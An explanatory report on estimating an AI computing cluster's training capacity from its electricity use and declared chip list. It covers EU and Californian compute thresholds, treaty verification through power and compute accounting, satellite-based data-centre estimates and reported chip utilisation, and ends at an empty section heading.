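# Estimating AI Training Capacity from Electricity Use and Declared Hardware

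## What does it mean to estimate a cluster's training capacity, and who needs to know?

Training capacity is the number of arithmetic operations a computing cluster could perform in a given period, such as a month, if its operator used it to train AI models. A cluster is a group of computer chips, often thousands of them, that work together on one task. To train a model, the chips run large amounts of data through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer knows how much arithmetic this took, but outsiders mostly do not. They can sometimes learn how much electricity a site draws, and the owner may choose or be required to declare what hardware is there. Estimating training capacity means using those two facts to work out how many operations the cluster could perform.

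### The quantities involved

The basic unit is the operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Adding up a shopping receipt with ten items takes nine operations. An operation is usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. A person who did one sum every second without stopping would work at 1 FLOP/s and finish about 32 million operations in a year.

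A chip's peak speed is the highest FLOP/s that its maker states for it. Makers state a separate peak for each number format, because chips handle shorter numbers faster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, takes 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second as the full speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A person doing one sum per second would need about 63 million years to match one second of the chip's work at that speed.

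Real workloads run below a chip's peak speed, for example because parts of the chip wait for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. A car with a top speed of 200 km/h that averages 80 km/h on a journey has a utilisation of 40%. Baker and colleagues give a utilisation range for AI chips from below 1% to around 90%, with training commonly near 50%.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours, is the amount it uses over a period of time. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, or 360,000 joules. A power reading at one moment can help estimate how fast a cluster's chips are computing, but only a record of energy use over weeks can help estimate how much they have computed in total.

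An estimate also depends on which power figure it uses. Rated power is the maximum that the maker states for a chip or server, and it is usually higher than what the equipment draws in use. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site that takes 12 megawatts from the grid to run 10 megawatts of computers has a PUE of 1.2. Public documents often give facility power. For example, a US executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) defines an AI data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load.

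### Capacity, use and purpose

"How much computing does this cluster represent?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a cluster has a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it on any work it does. Over 30 days it could perform about 10²⁶ operations, which is its training capacity for the month whether or not anyone uses the machines. If the chips were idle half the time, the cluster actually performed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If four fifths of those operations went to inference, which means answering users' questions with a finished model, then roughly 10²⁵ went to training, a tenth of the capacity.

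Getting from the second number to the third is difficult because a count of operations doesn't show which ones were used for training. AI chips in data centres also run work unrelated to AI. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier, the outside party that checks the operator's claims, could classify the work from its code, from how data moves between chips, or perhaps from the cluster's layout. Electricity figures alone do not help much. The 100-megawatt definition in the American order covers training, inference, simulation and synthetic data generation together.

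The line between training and inference has become less clear. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point to newer methods in which a model produces its own training material, or plays against itself, and then learns from the result. Much of this computation looks like inference but serves training. They propose counting all computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters of a model that the developer later releases, with specific exclusions.

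Not every rule requires all three answers. As Baker and colleagues point out, a cap on how much computing power somebody may own concerns only ownership, so the verifier can ignore how the chips are used. A rule against certain kinds of AI development is more demanding, because the verifier has to know how much of the computing went to development and how much to other purposes.

### Who asks

Researchers who track the growth of AI want these estimates so they can compare companies and years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers seldom supply such figures. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or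 compute allocation. An error of a factor of two is tolerable to a researcher plotting growth over several powers of ten, but it is more of a problem for a regulator who has set a specific threshold.

Regulators set such thresholds because training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is one of the few things about a model that anybody can estimate before it exists. Erben and colleagues add that training compute correlates with what the model can do, that outsiders can in principle check it, and that it rises with cost, so the burden falls on the developers with the most resources. They also acknowledge that the correlation with capability has weakened, partly because some recent systems gain ability from extra computation when they are used. They advise using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

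Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That puts the model in the class with "systemic risk", and its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a Commission page with the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to the article, though the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation). Technology's Legal Edge reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a provider may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk.

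California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's law, SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run has ended. If the invented cluster above did nothing but train, it would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about a month.

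The United States also had a federal threshold for a time. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to determine which large models could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary did so, the order counted a model among them if it required more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and was trained on a cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The 10²⁶ figure is an amount of work, while 10²⁰ is a peak speed, which a cluster has whether or not anybody uses it. At the H100 speed given earlier, that peak corresponds to about 50,000 chips. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a presidential letter to Congress, records that Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

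The European and Californian rules both start from what developers report about themselves. In Europe the provider notifies the Commission, and in California the developer determines whether its model is covered. The report it must publish when it releases a covered model has to include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but need not give the number of training operations. The California legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether parties other than the developer could verify which developers they cover.

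### From energy monitoring to compute accounting

A false report to a regulator is a domestic problem, but one between states that have agreed to limit training could end the agreement. Wasil and colleagues consider treaties that might forbid training runs above a certain number of operations or data centres above a certain size, and they examine ten ways of detecting violations, including energy monitoring. A country could obtain data about another's electricity grid through espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. If it knew with reasonable accuracy how much energy reached a data centre in total, they argue, it should be able to convert that figure into an approximate number of operations. They add that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations and that the conversion needs more research.

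Wasil and colleagues cite the precedent of economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity consumption and suspected exaggeration. This precedent only partly supports the idea, because a mismatch is a reason for suspicion, but a treaty limit on training requires a numerical estimate. Wasil and colleagues also describe the relationship between energy and computing speed as direct. Baker and colleagues, writing a year later, are more cautious and say there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with physical measurements of the chip.

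Baker and colleagues propose a comparison they call compute accounting, a term earlier writers used for estimating how much computing a cloud customer had consumed. In the newer sense, the verifier estimates how much computation the chips in known clusters performed and compares this with the amount that the operator's declared uses explain. If the declared uses explain nearly all of it, those chips cannot also have carried out a large undeclared training run, meaning one that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. Baker and colleagues accept that smaller jobs could go undetected within the margin of error.

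The comparison is of little use unless the operator actually did the work it declared. To test this, the verifier can rerun random pieces of that work on trusted hardware, a method for which Baker and colleagues cite Jia et al. (2021) and Shavit (2023). Compute accounting also covers only the clusters that the verifier knows about. Finding any others requires different tools, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards. The verifier needs to address both problems, since an operator who wants to cheat will presumably choose whichever route is less likely to be detected.

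Baker and colleagues argue for accounting in computation, even though electricity is much easier to meter, because high-end AI chips are fairly specialised, while accounting for every megawatt would include a great deal of activity that has nothing to do with AI. Power is therefore a way to measure what the chips did.

### What the hardware list and the power reading each lack

The first input to such an estimate is the hardware declaration, which lists the number, type and location of the chips. Combined with the manufacturers' peak speeds, it gives an upper limit on how much computation the cluster could do in a month. But it doesn't show whether the chips spent that month training continuously or sitting idle. The declaration also comes from the operator and may be wrong or incomplete.

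A power reading, the second input, depends less on the operator's word, provided that the verifier can trust the meter. It shows that equipment was running and how much energy it used. Converting that energy into a number of operations requires knowing the type of chip, the number format, the workload and how much power went to cooling and other overhead. Even for a known chip, Baker and colleagues expect that the verifier might only be able to list possibilities, such as one number of operations for a particular way of training a model and another for a particular way of running inference. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of the listed computations.

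The hardware declaration narrows the estimate of how much computation each unit of electricity supports, and the meter gives some indication of whether the chips were busy. The meter can also expose a false declaration, since a thousand chips cannot use the electricity of five thousand. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power draw constrains hidden computation "only weakly on its own". Even for a verifier who knew the declared number format, the largest hidden computation that the reading could not rule out was at least 41% of what the machine could do in the same period.

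## How is capacity calculated from electricity use and a list of hardware?

An outsider can calculate a cluster's capacity from a list of its chips, or from its power use and some knowledge of the chips. Both calculations are easiest to follow if we assume an honest operator with a complete list and an accurate meter.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Suppose a company owns such a cluster and trains a model on it for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The number of operations calculated from the chip list should then match the number calculated from the power reading.

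### From the chip list

The hardware calculation multiplies four numbers:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time in seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which helps developers work out whether a model passes the thresholds in the AI Act.

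The peak speed on the maker's data sheet may need to be halved. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but marks the figure with an asterisk because it assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, notes in the *Methodology* of its data centre database that such figures are double the speed that applies to most uses. Halving the H100 figure gives about 989 trillion, the chip's "dense" 16-bit peak, which the Commission also uses.

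Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 100,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they achieve about 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). That is about 30 times the European threshold and three times the Californian one.

The calculated capacity depends on the number format. Baker and colleagues use a figure of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the H100, which is twice the one used here and matches the chip's dense peak for 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If the example cluster used them and still reached 40% of peak, it would perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days. The European Commission counts operations in every format equally, so if a declaration omits the format, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two.

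If the number of chips in a cluster changes during a training run, the Commission tells developers to split the run into periods with a constant number of chips and add up the results. If only half of the 100,000 chips had been ready for the first 30 days, the total would fall to about 2.6 × 10²⁶. If a cluster has more than one type of chip, the developer uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

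One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The 100,000-chip cluster runs for 216 million chip-hours in its 90 days, nearly 600 times as many.

A developer can also estimate training operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, without using hardware data. For many large language models, the Commission's approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which the model trains. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. Outsiders can use this method only if the developer publishes both numbers.

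### From the power reading

The calculation from power has to work out the number of chips first:

1. Facility power ÷ PUE = IT power
2. IT power ÷ power per chip, including the chip's share of server and network = number of chips
3. Number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = operations

The second step has to account for the power used by the whole server, which contains ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment as well as the AI chips. NVIDIA rates the H100 chip at up to 700 watts. The DGX H100, a server with eight of these chips, uses up to about 10.2 kilowatts according to NVIDIA's data sheet. This is 1,275 watts per chip, or 1.82 times the chip's own rating. The example cluster has 12,500 of these servers, which together draw up to 127.5 megawatts.

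This is evidently where the 130 megawatts come from, since Scher and Thiergart cite the same data sheet. Their figure is therefore IT power, excluding cooling. At a PUE of 1.2, a meter at the site's grid connection would show 156 megawatts. A verifier who starts from that reading divides by 1.2 to get 130 megawatts, then by 1.3 kilowatts per chip to get 100,000 chips. The rest of the calculation is unchanged and gives 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

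Over 90 days, 130 megawatts add up to 281 gigawatt-hours, or about 10¹⁵ joules. Dividing by the number of operations gives 3.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per useful operation, or 3.9 picojoules with cooling included, at a PUE of 1.2. A verifier can then divide the energy on an electricity bill by this number to estimate how many operations were run. But the number depends on assumptions about the chip, the number format and the utilisation, so it only works for clusters that resemble the example.

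Sources differ on the power per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, uses a round 10 megawatts for a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the 156-megawatt reading would mean 156,000 chips. Epoch AI adds 14% to the power of the AI servers for the other computing equipment on a site, which raises the figure to about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per H100. The same reading would then mean about 89,000 chips. A rule of thumb is good enough to tell a large site from a small one, but here the first rule gives a chip count about 75% higher than the second.

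The source of the power figure also matters. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an economic analysis of ways to power AI sites in the United States, similarly builds up a site's load from eight-chip H100 servers. It calculates an expected load from the average power of a server and a maximum load from the highest power each server can draw. Operators typically contract with utilities for the theoretical maximum, so the contracted figure may be well above what the site actually draws.

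A verifier should use the rated power per chip with a contracted or design figure for the site's power, and the power each chip draws in use with a meter reading. Dividing a meter reading by the rated power, which is higher, will give too few chips.

### How much the inputs matter

The table changes one input at a time. In the PUE rows, the grid meter reads 156 megawatts and the verifier assumes a PUE other than the true value of 1.2.

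| Change to the example | Operations in 90 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (40% utilisation, all chips in use) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Utilisation of 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | −25% |
| Utilisation of 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | +25% |
| Assumed PUE of 1.1 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | +9% |
| Assumed PUE of 1.4 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | −14% |
| 80% of chips in use | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | −20% |
| 50% of chips in use | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | −50% |

PUE affects only the electricity calculation, where it matters less than utilisation because it varies within a narrow range. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to an older database of computing clusters, cites an average of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in 2023 and 1.43 for American data centres overall.

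Even with a perfect power reading, utilisation can change the estimate by a quarter in either direction. If the cluster draws 130 megawatts throughout, a useful operation takes 4.4 picojoules at 30% utilisation and 2.6 at 50%. The Commission accepts a developer's estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate within 30%, and uncertainty about utilisation alone could use up most of that margin.

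A verifier can easily count the share of chips in use twice. If utilisation is averaged over the whole cluster, including idle chips, the average already accounts for that share. The verifier needs to multiply by the share of chips in use only if the utilisation figure covers just the working chips.

Errors in several inputs multiply. With 30% utilisation and 80% of the chips in use, the cluster performs about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 40% below the base case. That is still well above California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the regulator would reach the same conclusion. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁶, which is about equal to the base case, would be much harder to apply to this cluster.

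### Checking the list against the meter

A verifier with a chip list and a power reading can calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with how much the site actually draws. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting and suggest it as a way to build confidence that a data centre contains no undeclared chips.

Suppose the operator declares the 100,000 H100s, but the computing equipment draws 200 megawatts. The declared servers would draw only 130 megawatts at their rated power, so the site must contain other equipment, perhaps storage, ordinary servers or newer chips than the list shows. The extra 70 megawatts could also power about 54,000 more H100s. If the meter is instead at the grid connection, inefficient cooling could also explain the excess. The operator can explain the difference by showing the verifier what uses the remaining power.

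A low reading has more innocent explanations. The operator may not have switched on all the chips yet, or may have little work for them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded an average of 72.5 watts for an idle H100 on the Kestrel supercomputer and 696 watts for one under a stress test. If an operator declared 100,000 chips and ran half at the higher figure while the other half sat idle, the chips would draw about 55% of their full load. The total would be almost the same if the operator had installed only 55,000 chips and kept them all busy. An inspector could tell these cases apart by counting the chips.

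The comparison is therefore better at exposing a list that is too short than one that is too long. But a reading that matches the rated total doesn't prove that the list is complete, because chips in use generally draw less than their rating, and undeclared chips could be using the difference. Scher and Thiergart add that the method is hard to apply in data centres that mix older and newer chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

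Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how the check works on a site with several types of chip. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 newer GB200s, with a total power of about 300 megawatts. If the H200 needs as much power as the H100, the older chips and their servers account for 255 megawatts. That leaves 45 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts for each GB200, which is plausible for a larger and newer chip, so the list is consistent with the power figure.

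Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 340 megawatts of IT power for the site, about 13% more. The 14% that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment might explain the difference, although the two sources may have counted different chips.

### Why power means little without the chip type

If the verifier has the power reading but no hardware list, the capacity estimate depends heavily on the age of the chips, because newer chips perform more operations with the same energy. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. Scher and Thiergart use a faster rate, about 1.6 times a year, while Epoch AI assumes 1.26 times a year in its cluster database for systems whose chips do not exist yet. At these rates, efficiency grows two to four times over three years, so a verifier who misjudges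 the age of the chips by three years could get the capacity wrong by a factor of two to four.

The H100's peak speed per watt is nearly twice that of its predecessor, the A100. The A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, according to *H100 white paper*, a summary of NVIDIA's specifications, and the Commission takes its peak speed as 300 trillion operations per second. That is 0.75 trillion operations per second for each watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100.

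Now suppose the 130 megawatts are split equally between H100s and A100s, and that A100 servers need extra power in the same proportion as H100 servers. The site then has 50,000 H100s and 87,500 A100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The same power would yield 1.6 × 10²⁶ if all the chips were A100s and 3.1 × 10²⁶ if all were H100s. The Commission's weighted average gives the mixed site a peak speed of about 551 trillion operations per second per chip. Using the midpoint between the two chips' speeds would overstate the total by 17%, because the site has more of the slower A100s.

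Two current sites differ in the same way. Epoch AI expresses their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. It estimates 276,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 1, or about 810 per megawatt of IT power. It believes the nearby Colossus 2 uses newer B200s and B300s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that site's capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts, or about 1,175 per megawatt, which is 45% more computing per megawatt than at Colossus 1. Both estimates are based on assumptions about which chips the sites use, so they illustrate how chip type affects the calculation but don't independently measure that effect.

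A large load may not come from AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Without other evidence, a verifier could not tell the example cluster from one of these mining sites.

### How Epoch AI estimates sites from the outside

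Epoch AI has done the calculation in both directions for real facilities. Its older database of more than 500 clusters, now retired, relied mostly on reported hardware. Where nobody had published the power draw, Epoch AI estimated it by multiplying the chips' rated power by the number of chips, by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by PUE. For 100,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.14, this gives 145 megawatts for the whole facility. Where the power was public but the chip type was not, Epoch AI sometimes estimated capacity from the power and the efficiency of the chips the site most likely contained. The database covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025.

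Epoch AI's newer database of data centres relies more on overhead images. After finding a site through news reports, company statements or satellite images, the researchers look for permits. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which shows at least how many generators it will have and how powerful they are. Operators often install enough generators to carry the site's peak load, but at some of the largest AI sites the backup capacity is far below the peak, so the researchers compare it with other evidence.

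Cooling equipment provides a second estimate. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and modern AI data centres usually remove it with large units on the roof or beside the building. The researchers can identify the type of unit and count its fans in a sharp satellite image. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The researchers multiply this figure by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power. They then multiply IT power by a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others to get facility power.

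They need to know the chip type to convert IT power into computing capacity. If no document names it, they infer it from estimates of which chips the company owned at the time, assuming chips go into use about three months after they are sold. A wrong guess affects the result in the same way as in the A100 and H100 example.

The cooling estimates have done well where Epoch AI could compare them with better information. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, compared with about 212 megawatts based on the water flow stated in a permit. Where the reference was less direct, such as a power estimate from the number of chips, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly based on these references, so the comparisons are not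 a fully independent test.

Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the example's 130 megawatts came from such an estimate, the true figure would probably lie between 93 and 182 megawatts. That corresponds to 2.2 to 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, or 1.6 to 5.4 × 10²⁶ if utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. These ranges assume that the researchers have identified the chips correctly.

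Using several sources for the same site can narrow the range of estimates. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six values for the power of each building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. An estimate based on one source can be wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not cover them.

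Satellite images can also test a company's claims. Earlier in Colossus 2's construction, Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Chips cannot run for long without cooling, so an estimate based on the claimed gigawatt would have overstated the site's capacity almost threefold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on Epoch AI's project, recommends such images as a separate check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

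These methods only work for sites that somebody has found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity as of November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The database probably omits many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold significant computing power.

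## How fast do chips really run during training?

Recent training runs have achieved from under a tenth to about half of their chips' peak speed. The 40% utilisation assumed so far for the 100,000-chip cluster is therefore only one plausible value. The true figure depends on the model, the number format, the network between the chips and how often the run breaks down. An outsider can try to predict it from the hardware or use the figures developers have reported for similar runs.

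### The roofline model

A chip can only compute as fast as its memory supplies data. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, turns this into an upper limit:

Speed limit = the lower of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move to or from its memory each second. Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte moved. When this number is high, arithmetic limits the speed and the work is compute-bound. When it is low, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data and the work is memory-bound.

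NVIDIA gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A calculation therefore needs at least 295 operations for each byte moved to or from memory to reach the chip's dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two N×N matrices takes about 2N³ operations. Each 16-bit number is two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6N² bytes, and the chip does N/3 operations per byte moved. The table compares a large and a small multiplication on an H100, assuming all the data starts in the chip's main memory.

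| | N = 8,192 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Bytes moved | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁵ |
| Operations per byte | 2,731 | 85 |
| Bandwidth × operations per byte | 9,148 trillion per second | 286 trillion per second |
| Speed limit | 989 trillion per second (100% of peak) | 286 trillion per second (29% of peak) |

Even the large multiplication would fall short of this limit in practice. Makers calculate the peak at the chip's highest clock speed, which it can't sustain under heavy load. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study from NVIDIA, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran a multiplication with N = 16,384 on an H100. The published peak assumes a clock speed of 1,830 megahertz, but the chip's power and heat management kept the average at 1,352, which limited the chip to 74% of its peak.

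### What changes in a cluster

The roofline model covers one calculation on one chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the model or part of the data and exchange results at every step. Each step ends only when the slowest chip has finished. According to the tutorial *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), communication takes about 10–15% of the time with 64 chips. If the developer divides the model into four consecutive stages, waiting for work from another stage takes a further 15–25%. On a cluster of 512 chips, placing a job on machines scattered around the network can make it two to three times slower.

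Software mistakes can reduce utilisation just as much. Pedersen and colleagues describe a team that accidentally left a debugging option on while training a robotics model on 256 H100s. Utilisation rose 2.5-fold when the team turned it off.

Failures also take up time. Reflection trained its language model Beam on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the run had to recover 103 times, or about once every five hours. It typically took ten minutes to resume and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it was back at full speed. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the 21.9 days. Of the remaining time, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, and the rest went to failures and lost progress. After a round of fixes, the productive share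 rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

Some runs lose less than this. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered utilisation by about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

The hardware list can also include spare chips that the run didn't use. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs in the meantime. The run's 6,144 chips would have occupied 96 racks containing 6,912 chips, so a verifier who counted the installed chips would overstate the size of the run by 12.5%.

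### How accurate are simulators?

Before committing a cluster to a training run, engineers use simulators to predict how long each step will take. A simulator needs a description of the model, the hardware and how the developer divides the work between chips. Some, such as Calculon, calculate the time for each operation from formulas, while others, such as vTrain, add up times measured on real chips.

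*LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested vTrain and Calculon on a 1.8-billion-parameter model running on Huawei's Ascend chips. Over six ways of dividing the work, the average error in step time was 1.9% for vTrain and 8.9% for Calculon. In a further test with eight configurations, vTrain's error was 2.1% when it started from a varied set of measurements and 11.8% when it started from a narrower one. Its estimates of the time the chips spent only on communication were off by 136%, so its error in total step time may be larger on clusters where communication takes up more of each step.

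Another test produced a larger error. For a model with 8 billion parameters on two chips, the simulator SimAI predicted 1.52 seconds per step, but the measured time was 1.91 seconds. The test comes from *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (2026), which introduces a competing simulator with an error of 1.8%. The comparison favours the new simulator because it had first collected timings from 256 steps of the same job.

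An error of 2–20% would be small compared with a verifier's other uncertainties. But these tests used small models, and only the operator knows how it divides the work between chips. A verifier could use a simulator to check whether a declared speed is plausible, but would struggle to predict the speed of an undeclared workload.

### Operations required and operations executed

There are two common measures of utilisation, and they count different operations. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's design requires:

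MFU = (operations required per token × tokens per second) ÷ peak speed

Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts every operation that the chips execute, including repeated work.

The main source of repeated work is recomputation. A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, followed by a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing these takes a lot of memory, so a developer who is short of it can delete them and have the chips calculate them again later. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a normal step takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Full recomputation adds a fourth, which makes HFU a third higher than MFU.

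Pedersen and colleagues found such a gap in a job on 256 GB200 chips. The training software reported an MFU of 26%, while counters built into the chips indicated 34%. Including the recomputed forward pass raised the software's figure to 33%. A verifier who relied on the counters and ignored recomputation would overstate the model's required operations by about 30%.

A developer's own MFU figure can also be wrong. One job on 288 chips appeared to be among the most efficient in NVIDIA's fleet, with an MFU of 54%, but the chips' counters showed only 26%. The software had used a formula that did not fit the model's design and overstated the required operations about threefold; the corrected MFU was 18%. Nobody would have noticed this honest mistake from the software's figure alone, so a verifier has good reason to ask for the counter readings too.

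### What utilisation have developers reported?

Reflection reports an MFU of 21% for Beam's main training phase when it was running steadily, and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Later phases with much longer texts reached only 13.7% and 7.7%. These two figures may be somewhat too low because Reflection's formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in a text, which make up a larger share of the computation as texts get longer.

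*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller project on A100s whose main phase averaged 21% MFU, with a best value of 31%. Pedersen and colleagues collected the largest sample, which covers 608 jobs run by a research group at NVIDIA. They describe 35–50% as healthy, but the average was 25%, and the jobs with 5,888 chips reached 14%. Older runs vary just as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

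| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, main phase (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% steady, 18% average |
| Beam, longest texts (2026) | GB300s | 7.7% |
| EngGPT2, main phase (2026) | A100s | 21% average, 31% best |
| 608 jobs at NVIDIA (2025) | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% average |
| LaMDA (2022) | Google TPUs | 56.5% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | NVIDIA V100s | 25% |

The design of newer models probably partly explains why recent figures are low. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. Of its 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion are active at a time. This saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to store the whole model and send tokens between the subnetworks. Memory speed has also grown more slowly than processor speed, so newer chips are more likely to wait for data.

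Epoch AI treats 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. Both ranges look too high for a run like Beam's, especially since MFU normally excludes downtime. Multiplying Beam's average MFU by the productive share of the 21.9 days gives only about 14% of the chips' peak over the whole period. At that rate, the 100,000-chip cluster would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in its 90 days instead of 3.1 × 10²⁶.

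A verifier who knows nothing about the workload should therefore assume that the chips averaged somewhere between roughly 10% and 50% of their 16-bit peak over the whole period. To estimate how much a skilled operator could do with the cluster, the verifier should use the upper end of that range, or even 60%. To estimate what the cluster actually did, the verifier should use the whole range unless the operator can provide logs.

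### How the number format changes the peak

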